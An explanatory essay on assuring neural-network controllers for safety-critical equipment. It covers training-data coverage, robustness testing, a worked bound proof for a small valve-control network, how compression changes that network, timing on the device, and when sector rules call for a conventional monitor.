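A large data set can cover a controller's operating conditions poorly. Suppose a distillation column's operating limits involve six quantities, such as feed rate and pressure, and engineers divide each into four ranges, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. One reading a minute for a year provides 525,600 examples, an average of 128 per combination. But if the plant spends 99% of its time in 40 combinations, the other 4,056 share only 5,256 readings, and many of those combinations have none.

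Training that minimises average error favours common cases over rare ones. The National Academies recommend listing the scenarios beforehand and setting a data requirement and an accuracy target for each. They also recommend that a separate team specify and collect the test data. A team that left start-up out of the training data might also leave it out of the test data, and the network could then pass without being tested on start-up.

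Robustness tests check how a controller behaves when its inputs are worse than usual. An engineer might add noise to the column's thermometer, delay its readings or hold one of them constant, and see how far the valve command changes. For vision networks, a tester can replace the background in an image of a pedestrian. If the network no longer recognises the pedestrian, it had been relying on the background. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand. According to the National Academies, networks had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on a well-known benchmark of manipulated images.

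All these tests try selected disturbances. For a small network, a proof can cover every input in a range.

### Proving a bound for a small network

In an invented example, a network adjusts the column's steam valve once a minute. Its input e is the number of degrees by which the column is too cold, between −5 and 5. Its output u is the change in the valve opening, in percentage points. The maker wants to prove that no command moves the valve by more than 3 points. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

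h₁ = max(0, e + 1)

h₂ = max(0, e − 1)

u = 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 2

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, passes the range of possible values through the network. With e between −5 and 5, h₁ lies between 0 and 6 and h₂ between 0 and 4. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives 12 − 0 − 2 = 10, and the opposite combination gives 0 − 8 − 2 = −10. The resulting bounds on u, −10 and 10, are too wide to prove the limit of 3.

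The network may still be safe, because h₁ cannot be 6 while h₂ is 0. Both depend on the same e. A more precise method splits the range at −1 and 1, where the units switch on. Within each piece the network is a straight line, so its extremes lie at the ends. (The last column is for a compressed version of the network.)

| Column too cold by | h₁ | h₂ | u, original | u, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
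| −5 to −1 °C | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 to 1 °C | e + 1 | 0 | 2e | 2e |
| 1 to 5 °C | e + 1 | e − 1 | 2 | 1.9 + 0.1e |

The original network provably moves the valve by no more than 2 points for every input between −5 and 5, including those that nobody tested.

Verification gets harder quickly as a network grows, because each unit can be on or off. Fifty units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, though verification programs can rule out most of them in bulk. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 such units. The National Academies note that such methods do not scale to large networks. Vision networks also pose a problem before verification can begin, because nobody knows how to define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car.

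The proof limits each valve command but not the column's temperature, so it covers less than an operator might assume. At 2 points a minute, the valve can still go from 50% to 70% in ten minutes. To prove a temperature limit, engineers need a model of the column and have to analyze the control loop over many cycles. If the thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the column can overheat while every command stays within the proven bound.

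### The model on the device

The evidence has to apply to the network that runs on the device. Suppose compression changes one weight in the example, so that the formula becomes u = 2h₁ − 1.9h₂ − 2. As the table shows, the two networks give the same output until the column is more than 1 °C too cold. If the column normally stays within a degree of its target, a maker that tests only normal operation will find no difference.

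At an error of 5 °C, the compressed network moves the valve by 2.4 points instead of 2, which is still within the 3-point limit. But its output keeps rising with the error and exceeds the limit beyond 11 °C, which the original network's output never does. The proof for the compressed network therefore holds only while the input stays in range, and something on the device has to check that it does.

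EASA wants applicants to document any optimisation, such as pruning or quantisation, and assess how it affects the model's behaviour. After converting the model for the aircraft, they should verify that it has kept its established properties. They should then re-evaluate its performance, stability and robustness, and consider how the training and verification hardware differ.

Engineers can check a compressed model against the original by comparing their outputs on test cases, as the Virginia group did with its shrunken insulin network, or by proving a bound on how far the outputs can differ. Testing leaves open how large the difference might be in an untested case. A proven bound is stronger evidence, but it is available only when the network is small enough. In the valve example, the networks differ by 0.1 × h₂, so their outputs can never be more than 0.4 points apart for inputs between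 −5 and 5.

A small network has an advantage in timing because it usually does the same number of multiplications for every input, whereas an MPC controller may need more calculation steps in a difficult situation. A network with 3,000 weights, at ten processor cycles per weight, takes 30,000 cycles per run, or 0.3 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

The rest of the device can make a network's response time unpredictable. On Nesti and colleagues' pendulum board, the slowest round trip through the network took more than ten times as long as the fastest. The network's arithmetic takes nearly the same time on every run, so most of that spread must have come from the operating system and the communication between the two parts of the chip. A manufacturer should therefore measure the complete path under full load and allow a margin, because the slowest run it observes may not be the slowest possible.

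### Alone, or behind a monitor?

Whether a learned controller may carry a safety function alone, or only behind an assured monitor, depends on the sector.

| Sector | Learned controller alone | Behind a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| General | ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses it, but sets no requirements | Also discussed |
| Road vehicles | Possible if the maker can justify it | Possible, but a Level 2 car also depends on its driver |
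| Aviation | Initially up to level C, with supervised learning | Existing rules cover a conventional monitor, and ASTM F3269 describes one architecture |
| Medicine | The 2023 guidance gives no answer specific to machine learning | The guidance recommends fallback modes |
| Industrial robots | No separate answer for learned controllers in the official summary of ISO 10218 | Protective measures apply to the robot as a whole |

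Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, leans towards the second option and states that monitors must limit AI systems. Aviation has the clearest limit, and it would exclude some controllers that other sectors might accept. In aviation, a failure that could kill even a few people normally calls for assurance level B or higher. An insulin overdose can kill one person, so by analogy a network that dosed insulin with nothing to check it would be over the limit.

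The argument for always requiring a monitor is that engineers can assure it by conventional methods. For example, they can trace the requirement "never more than 5 units in one dose" to an instruction in its code and test it with doses above and below the limit.

A monitor needs something simple to measure, such as the pressure in a column or the size of a dose. No hand-written program reliably recognises pedestrians, so a monitor for a car's perception has to be either another trained model or a crude rule. A crude rule can keep stopping the car needlessly, as the independent safety layer did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. If there is no driver to catch what it misses, a car's perception network is part of the safety function, whether or not a standard permits this.

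A sensible rule would depend on the hazard. If engineers can describe the danger in quantities that a simple device can measure, such as steam pressure or insulin doses, there is little reason to make a learned controller the only safeguard. If they cannot describe it that way, as with pedestrians, the learned component needs the full set of evidence about its data, robustness and timing, and the machine should operate only where that evidence applies.
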